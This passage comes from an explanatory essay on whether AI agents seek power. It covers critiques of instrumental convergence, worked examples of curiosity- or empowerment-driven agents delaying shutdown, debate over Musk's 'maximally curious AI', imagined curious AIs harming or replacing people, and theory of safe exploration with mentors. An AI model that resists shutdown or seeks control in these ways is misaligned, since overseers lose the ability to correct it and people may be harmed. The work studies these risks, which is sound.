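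Most real choices, however, open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between the ability to rule out any one outcome, which leaves a 1/3 chance of each of the others, and the ability to raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

| Agent | Chance of an outcome it likes if it rules one out | Chance if it raises one |
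|---|---|---|
| Likes every outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Suppose one ability lets an agent rule out a bad outcome and another lets it raise the chance of a good one. An agent that is easy to please prefers the first and one that is hard to please prefers the second, so we cannot say which ability gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney generalises this example to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. An agent faces a similar trade-off between investigating further and acting now, because it cannot spend the same time on both.

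The thesis predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining almost total power, because an agent that can bring about nearly any outcome does well whatever its goal. It predicts less in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. But Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

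### From useful to pursued

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges the thesis at an earlier point. Bostrom claims both that certain things are useful for many goals and that many agents will pursue them. The usual argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim, that agents will pursue these things far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent could know that a colleague's private messages would help with its task and still choose not to read them.

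Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues' theorem does not close this gap. They define power as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save whales or benefit humanity would seek it too. Avoiding shutdown is also far less extreme than disempowering anyone.

Thorstad also questions what it means to count reward functions. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and there are four ordinary rooms, the highest of 14 different rewards lands in Dreamland in 71% of arrangements. Most agents should then enter Dreamland and stay, by the same reasoning that predicted they would resist shutdown. If they would, the problem of resistance to shutdown has an easy solution. If they would instead recognise that all the states in Dreamland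 are much the same, counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.

Dreamland shows that the theorem's result depends on how one divides the world into states, which weakens any forecast based on counting alone. It does not show that real agents would accept shutdown.

Training also does not distribute values at random. Thorstad gives the example of his own values, in which helping an old lady across the street scores 1 and robbing her scores −100. Those numbers are easy to swap on paper, but he could not easily have grown up with the opposite values. He expects capable AI systems to acquire reasonable values in a similar way. As evidence, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. However, a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do during a long task. Developers also reward agents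 for finishing tasks, which could teach them to value useful information more than the restrictions on obtaining it. Thorstad's objection is therefore strong against arguments about what most possible goals imply, but it does not settle which goals training produces.

### Curiosity as a final goal

An agent with a curiosity-like drive pursues information by definition, so the gap between what is useful to it and what it pursues is smaller than for other agents. Whether it would also pursue the things that make learning possible is an open question.

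| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| An agent values learning for its own sake. | Nobody has shown this in a language model agent. |
| It always has more to learn. | A small environment runs out, and an agent's total information gain can have a limit. |
| It learns nothing after a shutdown, so it has a reason to keep running. | It has this reason only if it plans for future learning. |
| More access and computing power would let it learn more, so it has a reason to acquire them. | It may find enough to learn with the access it already has. |
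| It will act on these reasons even when people object. | Its curiosity may count for little beside its other goals. |

Whether curiosity leads a language model agent to pursue instrumental goals such as survival depends largely on whether the agent plans for future learning. A model that nearly always opens unfamiliar folders could meet the definition of a curiosity-like drive, but it would not necessarily protect its ability to open folders later. Reinforcement learning can encourage agents to protect that ability if it rewards them for the total curiosity bonus they will collect. For this reason, the agents that learned *Breakout* from surprise alone avoided losing their last life. Turner and colleagues cite such Atari results as an example of survival serving curiosity.

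Orseau and colleagues' knowledge-seeking agents also plan over whole futures, so they would avoid permanent shutdown like any other trap that ends their learning. A language model that learned curiosity by imitating people may not plan this way. But it could also have learned to imitate people who protect their work from interruption, so its curiosity and its response to shutdown need separate tests.

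### Can a drive for control come from learning alone?

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that an intrinsic drive can lead agents to seek power even when power brings no immediate reward. The paper starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Doing this would take an impossible amount of computation. A variant called Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions instead of searching every possible plan.

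Variational empowerment is an estimate of empowerment that replaces an exact calculation with a learned approximation. In simplified notation, the paper's formula is

*V* = *I* − *D*

where *V* is variational empowerment and *I* is empowerment itself. *D* measures how far Self-AIXI's predictions of its own actions differ from what the ideal policy would do. As Self-AIXI learns, *D* falls to zero and *V* rises to its maximum. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an ideal agent also maximises empowerment.

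The formula does not support this conclusion. *V* rises when the estimate becomes more accurate, even if the agent does not move to a place where *I* is larger. For example, *I* is zero for an agent in a room full of buttons that do nothing. If *D* falls from 0.5 bits to zero, *V* rises from −0.5 bits to zero, but the agent has no more control than before. Self-AIXI also ends up behaving like AIXI, which seeks control only where control leads to reward.

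Hayashi and Takahashi also describe a choice between a region the agent partly understands, where many actions are possible, and one it knows less about, where fewer are possible. If both offer the same short-term reward, an agent that cares only about reward might be indifferent, while an agent that seeks empowerment would choose the first because it offers more control. But a reward-seeking agent that looks further ahead could make the same choice, because more options may lead to more reward later. The agent also knows the first region better, so choosing it could reflect either a drive for control or a preference for familiar places.

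The conclusion is more plausible for agents that receive empowerment as a reward. But in Mantiuk and colleagues' grid with lava, such agents survived mainly by staying in place, so they kept the control they had and made little effort to gain more.

Hayashi and Takahashi extend their warning to an AI scientist that seeks the truth purely out of intellectual curiosity. They treat empowerment and curiosity as closely linked, but the risk from such a scientist would depend heavily on which of the two it had.

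### Four rooms and a shutdown notice

Suppose an agent has finished its task in a building with four rooms. At each step it can stay where it is or move to any other room. It knows everything about the building and has visited each room 99 times. Its operator then sends a shutdown notice, which the agent can accept or delay by ten steps at no cost. It receives no reward of any kind after shutdown. What it does depends on its drive:

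- **Information gain.** The agent has nothing left to learn, so it gains zero bits whether it accepts or delays. It is indifferent.
- **Count bonus.** The next visit to any room earns 0.1β. Ten visits spread evenly over the rooms earn about 1.0β in total, as much as the first visit to a new room. The agent delays.
- **Empowerment.** The agent can choose among four rooms, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits at every step while it is on and none after shutdown. It delays.

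An indifferent agent that decides at random would delay half the time, although the slightest disadvantage to delaying would make it accept. The same is true of an agent that cares only about its finished task.

Now suppose the agent has never entered the fourth room. It knows that the door opens and that one of eight equally likely pictures hangs inside. Looking at the picture would give it log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. The agent would now maximise its count bonus by spending all ten steps in the new room, earning about 5.0β. Empowerment is still 2 bits, because the agent could already choose among four rooms.

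| Drive | Shutdown at once | Ten more steps, every room explored | Ten more steps, one room unexplored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished task only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0 | 3 bits in total |
| Count bonus | 0 | 1.0β in total | 5.0β in total |
| Empowerment | 0 | 2 bits at every step | 2 bits at every step |

The unexplored room gives the information-seeking agent a reason to delay only until it has seen the picture, after which it is indifferent again. The empowerment-seeking agent's reason to delay stays the same however often the operator repeats the notice. For the agent with the count bonus, the reason fades with every visit but never disappears. A novelty reward based on each room's share of all visits, like the one Gruaz and colleagues used, would not fade at all.

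Even an agent that seeks only control can have a reason to explore. Suppose it thinks the fourth door is equally likely to be open or locked, and a failed attempt would leave it where it is. It would estimate its empowerment at 1.70 bits. Trying the door would show whether the true figure is 2 bits or log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. The average of these is 1.79 bits, so the agent can expect its empowerment to increase by 0.09 bits, which is how much the information is worth as a means to control.

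If Dreamland had ten connected states, it would offer log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of empowerment at every step, compared with 2 bits in the rooms. The empowerment-seeking agent would therefore enter and stay, while an information-seeking agent that knew what was inside would have no reason to go in.

Researchers could run a version of this experiment with language model agents. They would let an agent finish its task, offer it the chance to delay shutdown, and compare fully explored environments with partly unexplored ones. If the agent delayed only when part of the environment was unexplored, it would probably be seeking information. If it delayed in both cases, it might be seeking control, or it might doubt that its task was finished.

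### Satiation, short horizons and competing goals

A drive for information can run out, but a small doubt can end the information-seeking agent's indifference. If it is only 99% sure that nothing has changed in a room since its last visit, another look has an expected gain of 0.08 bits, which is enough to make it delay if delaying has no downside. Bostrom makes a similar point about an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep checking that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop unless checking has a downside or it has something better to do.

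Other goals can give an agent a reason to accept shutdown. Suppose accepting is worth 5 points, and each bit of information or empowerment is worth 0.1. The unexplored room is worth 0.3 points to the information-seeking agent, so it accepts. A ten-step delay is worth 2 points to the empowerment-seeking agent, so it accepts too. But if it could delay for more than 25 steps, the control it kept would be worth more than 5 points, and it would delay shutdown.

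The agent's choice therefore also depends on how far ahead it looks. If it discounts later steps by a factor of γ and could delay shutdown indefinitely, the control it keeps is worth 0.1 × 2/(1 − γ) points. That is 2 points when γ is 0.9 and 20 points when γ is 0.99, so only the more far-sighted agent refuses to shut down.

The information-seeking agent accepts shutdown at either discount rate, because the picture is worth at most 0.3 points. This protection disappears in a large environment. If a company's computer network offered one new bit at every step for a very long time, continued operation would be worth about 0.1/(1 − γ) points. With γ at 0.99, that is 10 points, twice the value of accepting shutdown.

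Giving the curiosity drive a low weight helps only while something else competes with it. A weak drive may hardly affect what the agent does during a task, but after the task even a weight of 0.001 per bit is enough to keep the agent exploring if nothing else gives it a reason to stop. The agent must therefore value accepting shutdown independently of the task. Nobody writes such values into a language model as numbers, so researchers would have to estimate them from behaviour, for example by offering longer and longer delays before shutdown and recording when the agent stops accepting shutdown.

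## Whether a curious AI would protect people

An agent that wants to keep learning has a reason to keep itself running, and may also have a reason to preserve whatever it learns from. Elon Musk has argued on these grounds that a very curious AI would protect humanity. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed some of the first curiosity rewards, has made a related prediction. Both are talking about a superintelligence, an AI so much more capable than people that people could not force it to leave them alone.

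### Musk's proposal and Schmidhuber's prediction

When Musk introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he said the safest AI would probably be "maximally curious" because, to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He doubted that all the solar system's other planets, moons and asteroids together were as interesting as humanity. He also preferred curiosity to programmed morality, because a developer who programs morality must decide whose morality to use.

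Musk repeated the argument in an October 2026 interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, which 虎嗅网 published in edited Chinese form as *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He said a humanity living on several planets would give a curious AI far more to study than a dead universe would. In another Chinese account of the interview, 华尔街见闻's *马斯克：人类在ASI面前是黑猩猩*, he adds that such an AI would want to protect people to see what they become. Musk still thinks AI could threaten humanity's existence. He expects a superintelligence to let people run their own lives, roughly as people do with chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

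In Schmidhuber's version, curiosity would protect people only at first. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he predicted that AIs would be "super interested in us" for as long as they did not understand life and civilisation. Later they would care more about other AIs and move into space, where there is far more energy. People would then depend on the AIs' indifference and distance. He called this later stage "protection through lack of interest" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*.

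Musk's argument needs four premises:

1. The AI values understanding for its own sake.
2. People are a rich source of understanding and will remain one.
3. Studying people requires keeping them alive, free and numerous.
4. Nothing else would teach the AI more for the same resources.

### Giving an AI the right kind of curiosity

A superintelligence would not necessarily be curious. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI can get the benefits of curiosity by calculating the value of information. For example, a curious person might dig in an odd patch of soil for no particular reason and find treasure. An AI without curiosity could notice that such searches sometimes pay off and decide to dig whenever it takes little effort. It would have no more reason to make itself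 love discovery than a driver has to learn to love opening car doors.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an AI that wants only to eat the tastiest cheesecake. It might use up a whole galaxy trying different recipes, then make the best one forever. They allow that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did, but doubt that the result would resemble human curiosity.

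This objection applies to curiosity that is expected to appear by itself, whereas Musk wants to build it in deliberately. The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that developers can do this reliably. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), he imagines an AI that is rewarded whenever it acts curious. It finds lost Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons, but it may have learned any of several goals that fit this behaviour. If it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system, it could do so by emptying the solar system. If it is curious only about things that already exist, it might stop people from having children, because children would complicate what it is trying to understand.

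Yudkowsky and Soares recount in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that xAI instructed its chatbot, Grok, not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The episode shows that a developer can aim for one trait and get a very different one, but it is only weak evidence about curiosity because the instruction concerned what Grok should be willing to say.

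### What an AI would find interesting

People are harder to predict than moon rocks and can do more complicated things, so Musk's comparison is plausible. But even curious people find some truths more interesting than others. *maximal curiousity is not useful* gives the example of a child who loves dinosaur facts and is bored by history homework. Musk's argument works only if the AI is interested in the parts of human life that people want to keep.

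Alexander imagines an AI that finds the formation of fingerprints the most interesting thing about people. It might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed people only nutrient sludge because it finds their food culture dull. The example is deliberately absurd, but an AI with a more plausible interest could also harm people. An AI fascinated by grief, for instance, might let people die because it would learn little about grief if nobody did.

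### Alive, free and numerous

Many researchers study fruit flies out of curiosity, yet, as Alexander observes, "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies." Scientists have occasionally built colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to experiments such as measuring how long a rat struggles before it drowns. Similarly, an AI curious about people might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

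Someone who thinks a curious AI would protect people can reply that captivity changes what the AI is trying to study. Captive people reveal little about how free people build cities or fall in love, so an AI interested in such things should watch without interfering. This is a good reason to leave some people free, but the AI could not learn everything it might want to know just by watching.

Suppose the richer residents of a town are also happier, and an AI considers two explanations equally likely: money makes people happy, or happy people earn more. If both explanations predict exactly the same records, further watching yields zero bits of information. Taking money from a randomly chosen half of the residents could settle the question and yield 1 bit. Giving money to a random half could do the same, so an AI that values only information has no reason to prefer the kinder experiment.

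The AI would also need far fewer than eight billion people to learn how people behave in general. If half of humanity has some trait, an estimate from a random sample of 10,000 people is typically off by about half a percentage point. A random sample of a million reduces the error to 0.05 points, and studying everyone else adds almost nothing. Curiosity would give the AI a reason to keep everyone alive only if it was curious about each individual.

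A curious AI might not need living people. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals as inconvenient, and run simulations from the scans. A complete scan would let the AI rerun a person's life under different conditions, which it could not do with the original. If studying the scan could answer every question that studying the person could, keeping the person alive would give the AI no more information.

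Scans of people might leave something out, and a crude simulation cannot reveal facts that its designer failed to include. An AI that recognised this would keep some of the original people for comparison, but it could keep just a few, in storage. Musk's wish to see what humanity becomes is a better reason to keep people alive, because a scan made today does not contain what people will invent later. However, an AI interested in the future of intelligent life in general could study simulated people or other AIs instead.

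### Better uses for the same resources

Musk compares everything there is to learn from humanity with everything there is to learn from the planets and moons. An AI deciding what to do next would instead compare how much more it could learn from each. Suppose studying people yields 100 bits a day in the first year and the rate halves each year, while a telescope using the same resources yields a steady 10 bits a day. In the fifth year, studying people yields only 6.25 bits a day, so the AI would learn more by switching to the telescope.

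Alexander expects the AI's interests to shift in a similar way, until it takes the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. Yudkowsky and Soares also conclude that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because they think happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

An AI that cares only about learning would take the Earth's resources if it could learn slightly more that way, even if it had plenty elsewhere. Schmidhuber points out that the rest of the solar system receives about two billion times as much solar energy as the Earth, so an AI that could use all of it would give up very little by leaving the Earth alone. But the AI would start on Earth, where the nearest materials are, and might need them to get into space at all.

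Schmidhuber's prediction that people will be safe because AIs will be indifferent to them has a related weakness. He told BCG that people do not exterminate ants just because people are smarter, and that ants still weigh about as much in total as humanity does. But someone building a house may destroy an ants' nest without any interest in ants, and Schmidhuber concedes that people have accidentally exterminated many species. His comparison suggests that some people might survive, but not that people living where an AI builds something would be safe.

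In a later talk, *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber (2024) predicted that future AI scientists would be very interested in how civilisation produced them. This interest could make them careful with archives and ruins, but they might not need living people to pursue it, just as historians study ancient Rome without living Romans.

### How the measure of curiosity changes the answer

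"Maximally curious" could refer to any of several intrinsic rewards, and each gives an AI different reasons to keep people or replace them.

| What the AI seeks | What it gets from people | What might give it more |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Facts it does not yet know | Experiments on people, and later other subjects |
| Surprise | Behaviour it cannot predict | Random noise |
| Novelty, by counting visits | Situations it has seldom seen | Disrupting ordinary life |
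| Empowerment | Results it can bring about through them | Obedient people, or machines |

How long an AI's pursuit of information gain would protect people depends on what counts as something to learn. If only the general laws of human behaviour count, the AI's uncertainty may run out, as Schmidhuber expects. If every particular fact counts, people will supply new ones for as long as they exist. But the AI would then value a correct list of what everyone ate for breakfast as highly as a scientific discovery that reduced its uncertainty by the same number of bits.

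An AI that seeks surprise would soon get less of it from people than from coin flips. A person choosing among eight breakfasts gives it at most 3 bits of surprise on average, and less once it has learned their habits, while flipping three fair coins always gives 3 bits. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a similar weakness and would reward something that people find very boring.

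With a count bonus, the AI's reward for ordinary life shrinks with repetition. If the AI treats all normal days in a city as the same state, the ten-thousandth day earns it 0.01β. The first day without electricity earns β, or 100 times as much, so the AI has a reason to cause a blackout. People also create new situations, so the AI might leave an inventive society alone for a while, but it could still earn more reward by adding disasters.

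Empowerment assigns no separate value to people, so an AI seeking it would value them more the less freedom they had. Suppose eight people each do whichever of two jobs the AI chooses for them. The AI can bring about 2⁸ = 256 different combinations, which gives it 8 bits of empowerment. If they all ignored the AI and did as they liked, they would add nothing to its empowerment, while replacing them with eight obedient robots would restore the full 8 bits.

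### Curiosity alongside other values

Musk's position is more plausible if curiosity is only one of the AI's values. In a December 2026 interview for *Tablet* magazine's podcast, which 虎嗅网 also published in Chinese, he said people should try to give AI values such as freedom of action, thought and speech. He praised a proposal that AI should maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. His ideal was Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which superintelligent AIs look after people.

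Even a modest concern for people would change the experiment with the town. Suppose the AI gains 0.1 points for each bit of information and loses 5 points for the harm done by taking the residents' money. It will then give money away instead, or leave the question unanswered. Its concern for the residents protects them, and its curiosity gives it a reason to find out how they live and what they need, without which even a well-meaning AI might harm them out of ignorance. But a curious AI with too little concern for people might harm them to learn something.

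An AI that maximised everyone's freedom would protect people more directly than a curious one, but it would still have to weigh one person's freedom against another's. Yang and colleagues faced this problem when their simulated assistant served both a user and a bystander.

Musk also sees truth-seeking as protection against falsehoods that developers impose. He argues that training a model to accept two contradictory claims may make its behaviour unpredictable and extreme. His example is HAL 9000, the computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*. HAL is ordered to take a crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and it satisfies both orders by killing them.

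HAL is fictional, and its problem is conflicting orders, which an AI with only true beliefs could also face. The broader argument for truthfulness is stronger, because an AI needs accurate beliefs to protect anyone, and people can check its reasoning more easily if nobody has trained it to deceive them.

But seeking truth is different from being curious. An AI that investigates few things can still be honest about them, and a curious one might lie to people to see how they react. Even a desire for accuracy can go wrong. According to xAI's summary of its launch, reproduced in *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, truth-seeking means reducing the error between what one believes and what is true. An AI that acts on the world can reduce this error by making the world simpler, as Alexander's AI does when it empties the solar system. A system that only models the world could seek accuracy without having this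 option.

Alexander agrees with part of Musk's case against programming one group's morality into AI. Even good values could prevent moral progress if developers fixed them permanently. He hopes an AI could eventually reason about morality, much as people who valued kindness and freedom came to see that slavery contradicted both. The AI would need good principles to start from as well as a desire for truth.

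For now, Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be as curious as possible, and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. An AI whose final goal was curiosity would have no reason to obey. Musk wants to avoid imposing his own values, but Alexander thinks he would still be choosing the AI's goal, and could not change it later.

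## What theory says about exploring without disaster

A curious superintelligence might harm people on purpose to learn something, but a much simpler agent can also do lasting harm by accident, because it often cannot tell what an action will do until it tries it. Theorists have studied how much an agent can reduce this danger on its own and when it needs help.

### Why most guarantees assume that mistakes can be undone

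Theorists often judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the reward it loses compared with a good policy while it is learning. A typical guarantee is that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Most algorithms achieve this by trying every action often enough to find the best one, and later rewards make up for early losses. This approach fails if the environment contains a trap, a state from which the agent cannot recover.

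*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It knows nothing about either action, so no algorithm can do better than guess. If heaven gives 1 point per step and hell gives none, an agent that guesses wrong misses out on a point at every later step, and its average regret never shrinks.

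Most theorists choose assumptions that avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and some reset it to its starting point at regular intervals. Others compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its present position. By that standard, an agent succeeds even if it is trapped where every action is equally bad.

These assumptions fit a video game, where a player who dies can start again, but not a setting where an agent can delete the only copy of a database.

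### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 5% are exploratory. If each of these 500 actions has a one in a thousand chance of leading into a trap, the agent has about a 39% chance of falling into at least one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). After 100,000 actions, the chance is over 99%.

A designer can limit the risk by making the agent explore less as time passes. If the agent explores at step *t* with probability ε*ₜ*, then

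total risk ≤ 0.001 × (ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + …)

When the probabilities shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite, the risk stays below a fixed limit however long the agent runs.

| Chance of exploring at step *t* | Expected exploratory actions in 10,000 steps | Risk in 10,000 steps | Risk over unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 39% | 100% |
| 1/*t* | 9.8 | 1.0% | 100% |
| 1/*t*² | 1.6 | 0.16% | 0.16% |

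If the agent explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, the risk of disaster eventually approaches 100%, but so slowly that it is only 1.4% after a million steps. With probability 1/*t*², the agent takes fewer than two exploratory actions on average, however long it runs. That is too few to tell a lever that pays 60% of the time from one that pays 50%, which usually takes a hundred pulls or more.

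Even an agent that explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t* can miss something important. Cohen and colleagues point out that some features of an environment may appear only at ever rarer moments. If a door opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent's chances of exploring at those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Over all time, the agent will therefore explore while the door is open only once on average, and there is a 29% chance that it never will.

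The calculation treats every exploratory action as equally dangerous. An agent that can distinguish commands that only read files from commands that delete them can explore far more for the same total risk. But it needs to know the difference before it tries either kind.

### A theorem about trying everything

Cohen and colleagues studied agents that never give up on finding the best policy. Their definition compares two values:

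*V*\*(*h*) − *V*(*h*) → 0

The history *h* is everything that has happened to the agent so far. *V*(*h*) is the future reward the agent can expect, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1. *V*\*(*h*) is the most that any policy could expect from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if *V*\*(*h*) − *V*(*h*) shrinks to zero, with probability 1, in every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any accuracy. The agent need not make up for past mistakes, so even an agent in a trap can meet the definition if no policy could do better from there.

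The theorem also assumes that, in its actual environment, no course of action brings the agent close to maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven".

Under this assumption, the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it presses a red button 100 times, finds nothing good and never presses it again. Suppose also that a second environment matches the real one until the 101st press, after which every reward is the maximum. This environment is computable too, so the agent's guarantee must hold there. But the agent behaves the same way in both environments, because it never makes the 101st press, where they first differ. In the second environment, it could always get a value of 1 by pressing the button again, but its actual value stays well below that. This contradicts the guarantee, so the agent can never stop pressing the button for good. The same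 argument applies to any finite plan that a program could describe, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

Some of those plans may be fatal. Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some minimum probability ε. The agent will carry out that plan infinitely often. The chance that the event has not happened after *n* attempts is at most (1 − ε)*ⁿ*, which falls to zero as *n* grows. If ε is 1%, that chance is below 1% after 500 attempts. This gives their theorem that, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

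If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues describe the second outcome as incapacitation, because an agent with wide powers would have to lose most of them to become unable to harm itself. A chess program would lose nothing by being unable to harm itself. An agent in a sandbox that reliably blocks an event also satisfies the theorem without harm, because the event was never accessible.

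A slightly weaker result holds for agents whose shortfall vanishes only on average over time. For these agents, any event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that the share of steps that offer an opportunity for it tends to zero.

### Agents outside the theorem

The theorem concerns unlimited time and gives no estimate of how soon a disaster would come. It also applies only to agents that aim to be optimal in every computable environment. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is not one of them, because it may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk.

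Cohen and colleagues show this with a simple choice. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never gives 1. The agent discounts future rewards by 10% per step. At the start, there is a 25% chance that the second action already gives 1, and trying it once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that it never gives 1 rises to about 99%. Another try would lower the expected value to at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring and will never discover the higher reward if it starts at step 101.

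Real agents can accept such a loss. Nobody has shown that any language model agent is asymptotically optimal, and models that settle on one lever within a few rounds show no sign of it. The theorem therefore does not predict that language model agents will destroy themselves. It does give designers a reason not to aim for a guarantee that requires an agent to test every possibility in a world with traps.

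### Letting a mentor explore

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. When it has enough to learn, it lets a mentor choose its actions for a while and watches the results. The mentor could be a person or an older program that people already trust. In simplified form, the probability that Mentee hands over control is

β = Σₘ [1 / *m*(*m* + 1)] × min(1, η*G*ₘ/*m*)

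where *G*ₘ is the information Mentee expects to gain from *m* steps under the mentor's control, and η sets how readily it asks. The information can concern either the environment or the mentor's own habits. The first factor is a weight, which is one half for a single step and one sixth for two steps, and all the weights add up to 1. With η at 0.1, a period in which Mentee expects to learn 2 bits per step counts as a 20% chance of handing over, and one in which it expects 0.01 bits per step counts as 0.1%.

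If Mentee gives little weight to rewards in the very distant future, the probability that it hands control to the mentor is guaranteed to fall to zero, and its expected reward is guaranteed to eventually at least match what the mentor could expect from the same position. The first guarantee holds because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it cannot keep expecting to learn much from the mentor forever. The second holds because Mentee learns to predict the results of the mentor's policy, so it would change its own policy if that policy did worse.

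Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also outperformed the mentor, while handing control to the mentor in only about 7% of steps.

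Letting a mentor act in the agent's place has an advantage over letting the mentor veto the agent's actions. A person may not recognise that a sequence of actions is dangerous when an agent proposes it, but may still never carry it out themselves because it is complicated and unfamiliar.

But Mentee's guarantees do not make it safe overall. It can still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it wrongly concludes that a place is safe. The guarantee about reward would hold even then, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who starts from inside the same trap.

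### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) set a stricter standard in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. The agent's total chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, must approach zero as the planned running time grows. A low average risk per step is not enough, because an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe.

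An agent that asks a mentor for help at a vanishing rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never causes one. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the mentor's answer there gives no clue about the other sections. Because there are far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them.

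The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that is simple enough to learn. A driver who always brakes when an obstacle is closer than a certain distance has such a pattern, since the agent has only one number to learn. The agent must also be able to carry over advice between similar situations. If *s* is the present state and *s*′ a state in which the mentor gave advice, Plaut and colleagues assume that following the old advice changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

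*L* × (distance between *s* and *s*′)

where *L* is a constant. If *L* is 0.02 per metre and the states are 3 metres apart, reusing the advice adds at most 6 percentage points of risk.

The agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm to propose each action. It looks for the most similar past state in which the mentor recommended the same action. If that state is close enough, the agent takes the action; otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random so that the algorithm keeps improving. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check keeps each one small. Unlike a curious agent, which earns a bonus for reaching an unfamiliar state, this agent responds to unfamiliarity by asking for help.

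The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with irreversible steps, no resets and infinitely many states. Plaut and colleagues start the agent and the mentor in the same state and compare the total rewards they collect, so an agent that enters hell while its mentor enters heaven counts as a failure, whereas a trapped Mentee does not. They prove that the regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question approach zero.

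However, the agent may need a very long time to become independent. If *n* numbers describe each state and the agent runs for *T* steps, the limits on its regret and on the number of questions it asks both grow roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). For a million steps, ignoring constants, the limit on questions is about 3% of steps when *n* is 1, 53% when *n* is 10 and 93% when *n* is 100. Describing a language model agent's situation would probably take far more than 100 numbers. Plaut and colleagues suggest that data collected in advance could reduce the number of questions considerably.

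The method also needs a reliable way to detect unfamiliar situations, which remains an open problem. For example, a command that erases a folder can look almost identical to one that lists its contents. And since the agent learns to do about as well as its mentor, it will be careless if the mentor is.

### Constraints and penalties

When no mentor is available, a designer can write the limits on an agent's behaviour into its objective. In a constrained Markov decision process, each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent must

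maximise E[Σ *r*] subject to E[Σ *c*] ≤ *d*

where *r* is reward, *c* is cost and *d* is the budget. If falling into a trap costs 1 and the budget is 0.01, the agent may take risks that add up to a 1% chance of falling in. At a risk of one in a thousand per exploratory action, it can explore ten times.

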